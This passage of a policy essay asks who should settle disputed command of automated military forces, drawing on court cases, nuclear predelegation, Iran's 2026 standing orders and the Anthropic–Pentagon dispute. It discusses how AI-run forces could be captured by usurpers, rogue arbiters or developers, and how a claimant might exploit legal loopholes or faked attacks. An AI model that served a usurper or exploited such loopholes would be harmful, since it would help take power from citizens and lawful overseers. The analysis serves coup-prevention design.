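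The soldiers therefore won the case, about six and a half years after they broke into the house. Taney's answer works for a state because the president can decide which government is legitimate. If the presidency itself is in dispute, asking the president is circular, and only Congress is left to decide.

American courts have sometimes intervened in presidential elections. In 2000 the Supreme Court ended Florida's recount 35 days after the vote. Al Gore conceded the next day, so we don't know whether the ruling would have settled the dispute if he had refused.

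### Who commanded the California National Guard

In 2025 American courts had to decide who commanded several thousand troops. National Guard soldiers normally serve under their state's governor, but a president can call them into federal service. On June 7, amid protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, President Trump called up 2,000 members of the California Guard over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. He relied on a statute that allows this during an invasion or rebellion, or when the president cannot execute the laws "with the regular forces".

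On June 12 a federal judge, Charles Breyer, ruled the call-up illegal and ordered Trump to return control to Newsom. Breyer put his order on hold until noon the next day, and an appeals court blocked it within about two and a half hours, so command never returned to Newsom. A week later the appeals court kept the block in place. It held that judges could review the president's decision but had to defer to him heavily.

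The Supreme Court took a stricter view on December 23, in a case about troops around Chicago. It read "regular forces" as the full-time military, which means the president can probably use this part of the statute only when he could legally use the full-time military to enforce the laws and those forces would not be enough. Three justices dissented. A few days later the administration stopped trying to keep the California troops, and the appeals court let a second order by Breyer return them to Newsom. The Supreme Court's reading is the leading one, but it came in an emergency ruling rather than a final judgment. It also does not affect the Insurrection Act, a separate law with broader powers to use troops at home.

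An automated Guard could have followed these rulings more easily than the ones in Abidjan, because a higher court's order overrides a lower one's and each order has a stated effective time. Software that ignored the effective time would have switched to Newsom and back in one evening. But Trump and Newsom each accepted that the other held his office, and both sides kept arguing before the same judges. The case is therefore good evidence that courts can decide which of two lawful commanders controls a force, but much weaker evidence that they could choose between two people who both claim to be president.

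### The bank with two sets of instructions

By 2020, the Bank of England faced the same problem as a drone unit with two rival commanders. It held nearly $2 billion of gold for Venezuela's central bank, which had two boards, one appointed under Nicolás Maduro and the other by Juan Guaidó. Maduro's board wanted to sell the gold and give the proceeds to a UN agency for pandemic relief. Guaidó's board told the Bank to keep the gold.

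The first judge held that Britain had recognized Guaidó as president, so his board counted. The Court of Appeal was less sure, because Britain might have meant that Guaidó was entitled to be president while accepting that Maduro was actually governing. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court agreed with the first judge that Britain had recognized Guaidó as president. British courts follow the "one voice" principle, under which they accept the government's statement about who leads a foreign state as conclusive. The foreign secretary had recognized Guaidó in February 2019, so the judges did not examine whether the Venezuelan constitution made him president.

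That still did not release the gold, because Venezuela's own Supreme Court had annulled Guaidó's appointments and the British judges had to consider whether to respect those rulings. In July 2022 the High Court declined to respect them. The gold was still in the vault about five months later, when the Venezuelan opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government.

Recognition gave the judges a short official statement they could apply without studying Venezuelan law. But a government recognizes foreign leaders partly for diplomatic reasons, and it can reverse its decision. A country's own army has no equivalent authority to ask, unless the country lets other governments choose its president. Côte d'Ivoire let the UN certify its election, but its leaders agreed to this before anyone knew who would win.

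The Bank could also afford to wait, since gold loses nothing by lying in a vault for another year.

### Legislatures, cabinets and electoral bodies

A legislature has the best democratic claim, and plotters would find it hard to intimidate hundreds of members one by one. It can vote in public, as South Korea's did in 2024, and the US Congress already announces who has won the presidency. Its weakness is self-interest, since members may take a side or promote one of their own. In Russia in 1993, the parliament was one side of the dispute. In Honduras in 2009, soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica. The same day, Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya called a forgery, then swore in its own head, Roberto Micheletti, as president. Soldiers can also lock the building, so a legislature serving as arbiter needs a lawful way to vote elsewhere.

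Cabinet ministers see the leader every week and would probably notice a stroke or a breakdown before anyone in parliament did. This is a good reason to give them a part in disputes over fitness, as the Twenty-fifth Amendment does. But they are poor judges of whether the leader won an election or broke the constitution, because he chose them and can usually dismiss them, and most of them lose their jobs if he goes.

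Electoral commissioners know how people voted, which matters most in a dispute over who rightfully holds office. In a well-run system they can publish the totals from every polling station, so that outsiders can add them up. But a commission cannot protect itself. On December 13, 2016, after Yahya Jammeh withdrew his concession, Gambian soldiers took over the electoral commission's headquarters and kept its staff out. A commission's finding is also rarely final, so a force that switches commanders as soon as it is announced may have to switch back after an appeal.

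### A head of state above politics

Many countries have a king, a governor-general or a president who performs ceremonies while someone else governs. This person is neutral in the dispute, at least in theory, and can speak to the whole army in one broadcast, as Spain's king did in 1981.

Australia's experience in 1975 shows how quickly such an arbiter can act and how much people may resent it. The opposition in the Senate was refusing to pass the budget, and Prime Minister Gough Whitlam would not call a general election. On November 11 the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, as caretaker prime minister. The House of Representatives voted no confidence in Fraser that afternoon, but Kerr dissolved parliament before the vote could return Whitlam to office. Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

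Everyone obeyed, including Whitlam, so the country had one undisputed government throughout. But Kerr had given Whitlam no warning, partly because he feared Whitlam would ask the Queen to dismiss Kerr first. A ceremonial arbiter whom one side can remove has a reason to act early and in secret. Because he is one person, plotters could also capture him and force him to announce whatever they like.

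### Senior officers

In August 2020 two retired Army lieutenant colonels, John Nagl and Paul Yingling, published an open letter on the website Defense One to General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They feared that Trump would lose the election, refuse to leave office and use armed federal agents to protect himself. They wrote that if he was still in the White House after his term expired, the military "must remove him by force, and you must give that order". They argued that Milley would be complicit in a coup if he stayed silent.

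Their reasoning is better than it sounds. The Constitution ends a president's term at noon on January 20, so Milley would have needed to know only whether that time had passed, without judging anyone's conduct or sanity. And officers would still be taking a side if they did nothing while a private citizen occupied the White House with armed men.

However, the chairman has no command over troops, so the order they wanted would itself have been unauthorized. If Congress had declared a winner, it would also have been unnecessary, because the new president could have given the order at one minute past noon, and the police or the Secret Service could probably have handled a trespasser. If Congress had not declared a winner, the proposal would have been dangerous, because Trump's term would have ended with no clear successor and Milley would have had to choose one. Later that month, in reply to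 written questions from two members of Congress, Milley wrote that courts and Congress resolve election disputes and that "I foresee no role for the U.S. armed forces in this process".

Graham Parsons, a philosopher who taught at West Point, argued more broadly in 2025 that officers owe a duty to civil society as well as to their elected leaders, and may sometimes have to resist even a lawful order that would turn the military into a partisan tool. They could resist by raising the alarm or carrying out the order slowly.

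Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, replies that this would make officers "unelected arbiters of constitutional order". He argues that they have no training in constitutional law, and that Parsons does not tell them what to do if the Supreme Court later upholds an order they resisted or declines to hear the case. Each faction in the army might adopt its own reading of the Constitution. He points to Egypt in 2013 and Thailand in 2006 and 2014, where generals claimed to be rescuing the country and repression followed. He also warns that deliberate delay is a crime under military law.

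Smith accepts that officers should refuse an order to stage a coup or shoot peaceful protesters. His argument is strong against officers who would block a policy, such as sending troops to the border, because they think it unwise, but weaker when the presidency is in dispute. He wants the people to govern, the courts to interpret and the military to obey, and he relies on a legal presumption that orders from "duly authorized civilian authorities" are lawful. When two people claim the presidency, officers cannot apply that presumption until they know which claimant is duly authorized. If the courts and Congress have not told them, they will have to choose one themselves or do nothing.

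For now, officers are better able than any other candidate to get a decision about command carried out, because units already obey them. In an automated force, they would keep that advantage only if they held the keys that authorize its orders.

### The company that built the software

A developer could settle a dispute over command within minutes by disabling the force or sending it an update. It might also be the only party outside the state with any power over the weapons. Forethought sees this power as useful and recommends contracts that limit what a government may do with military AI and give both sides a veto over particularly dangerous deployments, because a president cannot rewrite a contract alone.

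Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested how effective such limits are. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

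On February 27 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would cut the company off. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared it a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. It kept using the model during the strikes on Iran that month because, Abiri writes, Claude was too deeply built into classified systems to take out.

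Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two statutes, and the courts have disagreed:

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation while the case continues |
| August 27 | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Strikes down the designation under one statute as unlawful retaliation |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upholds the designation under the other statute, two to one |

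Judge Rita Lin called the government's supporting record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit with a real fear of sabotage. The statute before her covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she did not think it applied to a company enforcing its contract in good faith.

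The statute in the Washington case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

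On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

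Anthropic's two limits would have applied to any president, and the company never claimed a right to choose the commander-in-chief. But under the Washington court's reading, a company might also be "manipulating" its product if it trained its model never to surround a parliament and the Pentagon considered that task authorized by the contract. Such a limit would be safer in a statute than in a company's own rules.

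The White House had meanwhile ruled out the more drastic option. NSPM-11, the memorandum of June 2026, requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the federal government's "knowledge and approval". Nguyen and Horowitz sum up this demand as no "kill switches". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

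The rule makes sense in wartime, when generals don't want their drones to depend on the goodwill of a company's chief executive. It also protects the country against a developer who wants to take over. But it does not specify whose approval counts as the federal government's when the presidency is disputed. A usurper who controlled the Pentagon could approve an update that installed his own key, and the company could not lawfully keep a means of refusing the update or switching the force off.

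Even without that rule, a developer would be a bad arbiter. Nobody elected it, and it depends on the government for contracts. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, and a claimant in office could threaten any supplier with the same treatment. Abiri credits the company with resisting harder than any other large AI developer, but argues that such matters should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He adds that publishing a company's rules makes them transparent but not legitimate. In 2023, Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for a model, and only about half of the result overlapped with the company's own principles.

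### The candidates compared

| Institution | Speed | Independence | Finality | Resistance to coercion | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Two weeks with a strict deadline, otherwise months or years | Good, unless one claimant chose most of the judges | Strong in law | Weak: a few known people | Through officials, unless they have their own signing key |
| Legislature | Hours, if it can meet | Poor when its own leaders stand to gain | Strong where the constitution gives it the last word | Good, though troops can lock the building | By public vote |
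| Cabinet | Hours | Poor: the leader appoints it | Weak if others can review its decision | Weak | Good, through the defense minister |
| Senior officers | Minutes to days | Mixed: the leader promotes them | None in law | Mixed: armed, but rivals can arrest them | Best at present |
| Electoral body | Days | Depends on who appoints it | Often provisional | Weak | By public announcement |
| Ceremonial head of state | Hours | Good, unless a claimant can remove him | Depends on the constitution | Very weak: one person | One broadcast |
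| Developer | Minutes | Poor: the government is a customer | None in law | Weak: the government can ruin it | Direct, unless the law forbids it |

No institution passes every test, and the best choice depends on the kind of dispute. When the dispute is over title, an electoral body that publishes its count and a court with a short, fixed deadline like Kenya's work well together, provided both finish well before the old term ends. When it is over fitness, ministers can act quickly and a legislature can check them afterwards. Disputes over conduct are the hardest, because the leader still holds office and is often attacking the institutions that might judge him. A legislature with a narrow power, such as the power to end martial law, has the best record in these disputes, though there have been very few cases.

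### When the arbiter itself takes over

Whichever body decides, the law will sometimes be unclear, and the software will need a way to interpret it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss three ways to do this in the Forethought report and find each dangerous.

A machine could follow the intent of whoever wrote the law or the instructions for how an AI model should behave. This would help with the Twenty-fifth Amendment's four-day gap, because Congress debated it in public. But the author of a model's instructions may have intentions that nobody else can find in the text, and a machine that guessed them correctly would be serving the author.

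The second way is to train the machine to predict how an appointed committee would interpret the rules, and to act on that prediction. Courts already do something like this for people. The report argues that machines which always defer to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, soldiers would probably ignore it, and the judges know this, but machines built to defer would obey. The report suggests having the machines predict what the members would decide in their right minds and in good faith, which would help if the members were being coerced. It concedes that this standard is less well defined. The standard also gives much of the judgment back to the machine.

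Finally, the machine could rely on the text alone and decide what a reasonable reading is. It might then act on a loophole no one foresaw, and a claimant with good lawyers, or a good AI model, would look for one. The report recommends none of the three outright. It advises developers to search for as many strange and controversial cases as they can, test the models and their instructions on them, and choose the principles that fail catastrophically least often.

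The objection to committees applies to every institution in the table, since an automated force that accepts any finding from its arbiter is in effect commanded by that arbiter. Designers can reduce the danger by letting the arbiter decide only who commands, and only from a closed list of names. Suppose five of nine judges can settle who is president. If the force accepts any name, they can appoint one of themselves. If it accepts only candidates who won electoral votes and officials in the legal line of succession, the judges can still install the wrong person, but they need someone on the list to agree and cannot take the office themselves.

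Someone would also have to choose who is on a closed list, and a president who appoints the cabinet fills much of the line of succession himself. The designers would therefore have to settle the list before the dispute began, and decide what happens if everyone on it is dead or in a plotter's custody.

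## What automated forces should do while command is disputed

Every arbiter takes time to decide who commands. South Korea's Assembly needed about two and a half hours in 2024, and Kenya's Supreme Court has 14 days. Until the arbiter decides, an automated force with orders from two claimants follows its default behavior, which its builders have to choose in advance. No default is neutral, because even keeping drones in their hangars leaves the outcome to whoever has the most human soldiers.

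Builders can choose among six main defaults or combine several of them:

| Default behavior | Who gains | How a claimant could exploit it | If a foreign state attacks meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the last undisputed commander | The incumbent | Lose an election, dispute the result and keep the drones | The force fights as usual |
| Stop everything | Whoever has more human troops or already holds the government buildings | Start a dispute just before sending in loyal soldiers | The force does nothing |
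| Defend against foreign attack only | Much the same people, though the country stays protected | Fake or provoke a foreign attack | The force fights back, but nobody can order an offensive or a ceasefire |
| Act only on orders both claimants confirm | Whoever benefits from delay | Refuse to confirm until the other side gives something up | The force fights if both confirm in time |
| Hand control to officers on the spot | Whichever claimant the officers prefer | Put loyal officers in those posts beforehand | The force fights, perhaps with poor coordination |
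| Follow instructions sealed in advance | Whoever wrote them | Write them while in office, or create the situation they describe | The force does what the authors planned, which may not suit the attack |

Obeying the last undisputed commander is riskier than it looks, because that person is nearly always the incumbent, and the rule would reward a president who loses an election and refuses to admit it. In the United States, it would also be illegal from noon on January 20, when the old president's term ends. An authority record that expires at noon would solve that problem, but the force would then need a different default for whom to obey afterward.

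Stopping everything is the simplest rule to build and test, but builders still have to specify what "stop" means, because a drone that is blocking the road to parliament would still block it after stopping. A better version of the rule would send every unit back to base, away from the buildings in dispute.

Requiring both claimants to confirm an order has a partial precedent. During the Cold War, the British prime minister had a role in authorizing American nuclear strikes from bases in Britain, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom*. But the president and the prime minister each held an undisputed office, and they faced the same enemy. Two people who want the same office would probably agree to shoot down incoming missiles or send drones to an earthquake zone, but to little else. The software also has to identify which two people count as claimants, or a third could demand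 a veto.

Handing control to officers would bring back the slow obedience that helped in Seoul. But a heavily automated force would have few officers with the training and working controls needed to take over. If one captain controls 500 drones, a claimant who wins him over gains the equivalent of a battalion.

### Orders written for a missing leader

Governments have used sealed instructions since early in the Cold War, mainly because they feared that a nuclear attack would kill the leader or cut him off. In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized a few senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time, or no way, to ask him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower kept tightening the wording of the detailed instructions. He wanted only six or seven commanders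 to read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The instructions were for major attacks, whether nuclear or conventional, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if the Soviet bloc had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional forces.

Part of the text for the Strategic Air Command survives in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The memorandum authorizes a commander to act only when there is clearly no time for a decision by the president or another person "empowered to act in his stead". The commander must make sure that he does not assume this power "through accident or misinformation", and he loses it as soon as he can communicate with either of them. The Atlantic commander's version, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*,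 also required him to warn crews on their way to retaliate that they might be recalled. Designers of automated forces could copy all these limits.

Later orders were much cruder. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that by 1968, if an attack left the president dead or missing, the plan, code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental and regardless of which country was responsible. The two countries had fallen out years before, but the orders still treated them as one enemy. Very few people could have noticed this mistake, because very few could read the orders. On October 14, 1968, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford recommended allowing a response against only one of the countries, according to meeting notes published by the National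 Security Archive, and President Lyndon Johnson approved the changes that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some advance authority still existed.

Each new British prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. The letters are sealed, to be read if a nuclear attack has killed everyone in authority. Forces News lists four possible instructions "as far as we know": retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or put the submarine under American or Australian command.

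The list is weakly documented. War History Online's *Letters of Last Resort* traces it to a 2008 BBC radio documentary. The defence ministry keeps each letter only until a new one replaces it, according to a freedom-of-information reply reported in Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. Thin Pinstriped Line (2024), a British defence blog, suggests that the letters matter far less than people assume. If the list is right, its last option is the most interesting for an automated force because it names a new commander instead of giving an order.

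The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. If normal communications failed, special rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on a retired Soviet officer who worked on the system, the leadership had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis, contact with the leadership had to fail, and sensors had to detect nuclear explosions. A few duty officers in a deep bunker would then decide whether to launch the rockets. Western readers often know Perimeter as the "Dead Hand" and imagine that it would start a nuclear war by itself, but by Hoffman's account, Soviet leaders considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

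Other researchers treat the relay rockets and the procedure for retaliating without the president as separate. Nearly all of the public evidence comes from interviews and a few former officers, so the details are uncertain. In both accounts, the Soviet Union kept people in the procedure even for retaliation after the whole leadership was dead.

### No commander and two commanders

All three arrangements are for a leader who has gone silent, but in a disputed presidency two people are sending orders. If an American commander in 1960 had telephoned Washington and reached two men who each said he was president, he would have lost his advance authority, because he could communicate with at least one person empowered to decide. He would have had no instructions for determining which one. A British submarine commander would have had no reason to open the letter, because Britain would still have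 had a government, even if two groups claimed to be it. Perimeter would have done nothing without nuclear explosions.

None of these systems would have fired because of a disputed election, which is reassuring. But while a force that copies one of them will work well if the president dies, it will have no rule for whose orders to obey if he loses an election and refuses to leave.

The two situations also call for opposite defaults. When nobody is in command, delegating more power to subordinates keeps the country defended, and there is no rival for them to help. When two people claim command, the same delegation lets each claimant recruit subordinates separately. A force therefore has to work out which situation it is in before choosing a default, which can be hard, as Gorbachev's silence at Foros showed.

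### Iran's standing orders in 2026

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the commander of all Iran's armed forces. They also killed the defense minister, the army chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards. The Guards, who control the ballistic missiles, had prepared for such a loss. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026) reports that Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, had divided command into 31 cells that could fight alone. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* explains that each province has its own headquarters and chain of command. Reuters reported that commanders had also named successors across three ranks.

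Iranian units kept firing missiles and drones, including at countries that were not fighting Iran. On March 1 Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that an attack on Oman, which had mediated in recent talks with the United States, was "not our choice". He said the units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given to them in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026).

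An interim council of three men took over Khamenei's powers, which in theory included command of the armed forces (Gulf News, *Iran apologises for strikes on Gulf states, but attacks continue*). On March 7 one of them, President Masoud Pezeshkian, apologized to Iran's neighbors and said the council had decided the day before not to target them "unless we are attacked from their side", Rudaw reported. The attacks continued, and the same day another member, the judiciary chief Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, wrote that the enemy was using some countries in the region and that "intense attacks on these targets will continue", according to *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy, 2026).

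It is unclear whether the standing orders had run out of control. Pezeshkian suggested they had, saying that the armed forces, "left without commanders, acted on their own authority", according to The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash*. But he had an obvious reason to blame dead commanders for attacks that had angered the whole region. The Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, doubts his account in *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* because Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day. That looks coordinated, although a detailed plan written beforehand could produce the same pattern. It is also unclear why the strikes continued after March 6. Some units may not have received the new order, or the Guards may have preferred Mohseni-Ejei's view to Pezeshkian's.

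The case is good evidence that advance orders can keep a force fighting after its leaders die. It also suggests that such orders are harder to cancel than to issue, because the authority that should cancel them may be weak or divided. An automated force with the same orders would have needed a rule about whose signature could cancel them. If the rule had accepted signatures from two of the three council members, a signed copy of the March 6 decision might have stopped the strikes. The software would also have had to interpret "attacked from their side", and the Iranian leaders disagreed about whether a country that hosts American bases counts as an attacker.

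Iran's leadership remained unsettled well after March. Reuters' *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026) reported in late April that Iran no longer had a single undisputed arbiter. According to Sharifi's *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, was still filling gaps in the command structure that summer and made six military appointments in 48 hours.

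### Who may declare a dispute

Each default needs a trigger, an event that switches it on, and a badly chosen trigger can ruin a good default. If any candidate could switch it on by objecting, Donald Trump could have kept an automated force frozen for the more than two months he disputed the 2020 election result. If only the sitting government could declare a dispute, a president who wanted to keep control of the force could deny that there was one.

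Loss of contact and news reports are poor triggers too, since plotters can cut a telephone line or fake a report.

A more promising trigger is a conflict between official findings. The law would list a few bodies with the power to decide who holds command, such as the electoral commission, the highest court and the legislature. The force would switch to its default when two of them issued signed findings that named different commanders. Software can check for this without determining which finding is right. The rule would have taken effect in Côte d'Ivoire on December 3, 2010, when the Constitutional Council contradicted the electoral commission. The false American electors' certificates of 2020 would not have triggered it, because no listed body issued them.

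The rule would also have missed the Soviet coup, at least at first, because the plotters were holding the man who could most easily have contradicted them and no official body had yet done so. For disputes over fitness, designers could add a separate trigger, such as the signed declarations under the Twenty-fifth Amendment. Disputes over conduct mostly wouldn't trigger the rule, since the official bodies still name only one commander.

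A loser with one friendly court could still create a conflict on purpose, as Gbagbo arguably did. Designers can't prevent that entirely, but they can make it less rewarding:

- **A high threshold.** If the legislature is one of the bodies on the list, a handful of members should not be able to act for it. The American one-fifth rule for objections to electoral votes is a possible model.
- **One use.** The same objection should not start a new freeze after the arbiter has rejected it.
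- **No prize.** The default should not give the objector what he wants. A defeated incumbent has little reason to start a dispute if the drones then go back to base and stop taking his orders.
- **A time limit.** The default should end after a fixed period, say ten days, even if the arbiter has not decided.

The time limit is hard to design because the force has to obey somebody when the limit runs out, and whichever claimant that is, incumbent or challenger, will try to delay the arbiter. The law could make the last certified result stand unless the arbiter overturns it in time. That puts the burden on whoever objects to the result, which seems right in a country whose officials usually count votes honestly. But where the incumbent controls the count, this rule would give him control of the force after ten days.

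### A comparison with invented figures

Whether an automated force should obey the incumbent or freeze by default depends on how the risk of serving a usurper compares with the risk of a foreign attack. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that the incumbent is a usurper, and that serving a usurper does the country 100 points of harm. The expected harm from obeying him is then 50 points. Suppose also that a force that obeys somebody can deter or defeat any foreign attack, while an attack on a frozen force does 1,000 points of harm. If the chance of an attack during the dispute is *p*, the expected harm from freezing is 1,000*p*, which is less than 50 as long as *p* is below 5%.

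A force that defends only against foreign attack would beat both alternatives if it worked perfectly, because the expected harm would be zero. More realistically, suppose it reduces the harm from an attack from 1,000 to 200. Suppose also that a claimant has a 10% chance of getting it to serve him anyway, for instance by faking an invasion. That chance adds 10 to the expected harm, for a total of 10 + 200*p*.

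| Chance of foreign attack | Obey the incumbent | Stop everything | Defend against foreign attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 25% | 50 | 250 | 60 |

With these numbers, freezing is best if the chance of attack is below 1.25%, obeying the incumbent is best above 20%, and defense only is best in between. That middle range probably includes many real disputes, but the result depends on the guess that a claimant would rarely manage to misuse the defensive force. If his chance of misusing it were 45% instead of 10%, defense only would have an expected loss of 55 at a 5% chance of attack, the worst of the three.

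The calculation leaves out several factors that could reverse the result. For example, it assumes that a freeze does no harm at home, but a usurper with enough human troops can win while the drones are parked. If that happened 30% of the time, freezing would be better than obeying the incumbent only when the chance of attack was below 2%.

It also treats the two probabilities as fixed, although the default would affect both. A foreign government that knows the force will freeze has more reason to attack. An incumbent who knows he will keep the force has more reason to dispute a defeat, so usurpers would make up a larger share of the incumbents in disputes than the 50% in the example.

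The right choice also depends on how long the dispute lasts. If the chance of attack is 0.5% a week, a one-day freeze adds little risk. Over a 17-week standoff, about as long as the one in Côte d'Ivoire, the total chance of attack is about 8%, and freezing throughout is the wrong choice. A force could therefore freeze for the first few days and switch to defense only if the dispute continues.

The calculation also assigns points for the country as a whole, but a family in the capital would score a coup and an invasion very differently from a family near the border.

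### A bar on using autonomous weapons against citizens

Some of the danger would disappear if the law and the software barred armed forces from using autonomous weapons against their own country's citizens. This would be only a partial default, since it would not determine whom the force should obey or what it should do abroad. But it would apply all the time, so it would need no trigger and would cover a president like Yoon as well as two claimants in a contested election.

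The United States already has a weaker version of this bar for human forces. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally makes it a crime to use the full-time military to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The Insurrection Act allows it in emergencies, and the president decides whether an emergency exists. A bar on automated forces with the same exception would do little in a self-coup, because the president leading the coup could invoke the exception.

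A strict bar has awkward edge cases:

- **Citizenship.** A drone can't see a passport. The rule would have to protect everyone inside the country's borders, which would include an invading army unless the rule made an exception for one.
- **Armed rebels.** The Turkish pilots who bombed parliament in 2016 were citizens. A strict bar would forbid automated air defenses to shoot them down, but an exception for armed rebels would invite each claimant to describe the other's supporters that way.
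- **Territory.** Governments disagree about borders. Russia claims Crimea as its own land and would also decide who counts as an invader there.
- **Force without weapons.** Drones can close a road, jam telephones or follow members of parliament home without firing at anyone. In Seoul, keeping 151 lawmakers out of the chamber would have been enough.

The last case is the most serious, because a self-coup may depend more on obstruction than on killing. The ban should also cover blocking, detaining and tracking people, at least around parliament, the courts and vote-counting sites. Police and human soldiers could still deal with rebels and terrorists. That would be slower, and some people would die as a result, but people, who can hesitate, would still carry out the operations where hesitation has mattered most.

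A claimant could also get around the bar by provoking a crisis abroad. A force that obeyed the bar perfectly could still have flown Yoon's drone missions over North Korea.

### Writing the default down beforehand

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive, which could hold rules for what automated forces do while command is disputed. She models it on the advance care directives in which patients record which treatments they want if they can no longer decide. Before a mission, a commander would specify what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for people to follow, and would accept responsibility for the result.

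The commander would write the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts after long practice in simulation, where they would slow fast operations and speed up slow ones so that people could think through each decision. The directive would cover the permitted missions, the legal limits, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, lines of responsibility, and the records needed for later review.

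Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few people can foresee the choices they will face. She hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, since builders can restrict them to a few functions and their goals won't change. These advantages solve only part of the problem, because the people writing a directive for a disputed presidency would have as much trouble foreseeing the crisis as patients have foreseeing their choices, and a machine whose goals never change will carry out even a bad instruction.

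Her proposal also assumes that one known commander signs the directive and later takes back control. Her suggested contents do not include what to do if two people claim that role. A national directive for the drone unit outside parliament could fill the gap by combining several defaults:

1. If two bodies on the legal list sign findings that name different commanders, return to base and stay away from parliament, the courts and the electoral commission.
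2. Intercept missiles and aircraft that cross the border if at least two independent sensors confirm them. Do not strike targets abroad.
3. Carry out any other lawful order that both claimants sign.
4. Resume normal operations when the arbiter's signed finding arrives. After ten days, follow the last certified result.

Devitt notes that a patient's directive carries less weight if the patient made it after a single conversation or with misleading information. By the same standard, a president should not write the directive for automated forces alone. The legislature could pass it as a law, and lawyers from the main parties could test it in exercises based on the events in Abidjan, Foros and Seoul.

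A law would also make the directive public, unlike Eisenhower's instructions or the British letters. Foreign governments would then know exactly when the force is restricted, which is a real drawback. But politicians are less likely to start a dispute to gain control of the drones if they know beforehand that it won't work, and outsiders could look for the kind of mistake that survived in the secret American orders until 1968.

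Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against coups when they don't know who might stage one. For the same reason, rival parties should find it much easier to agree on a default several years before an election, when neither can tell which of them will lose, than in the final month, when the polls give one of them a good idea of who will want to dispute the result.
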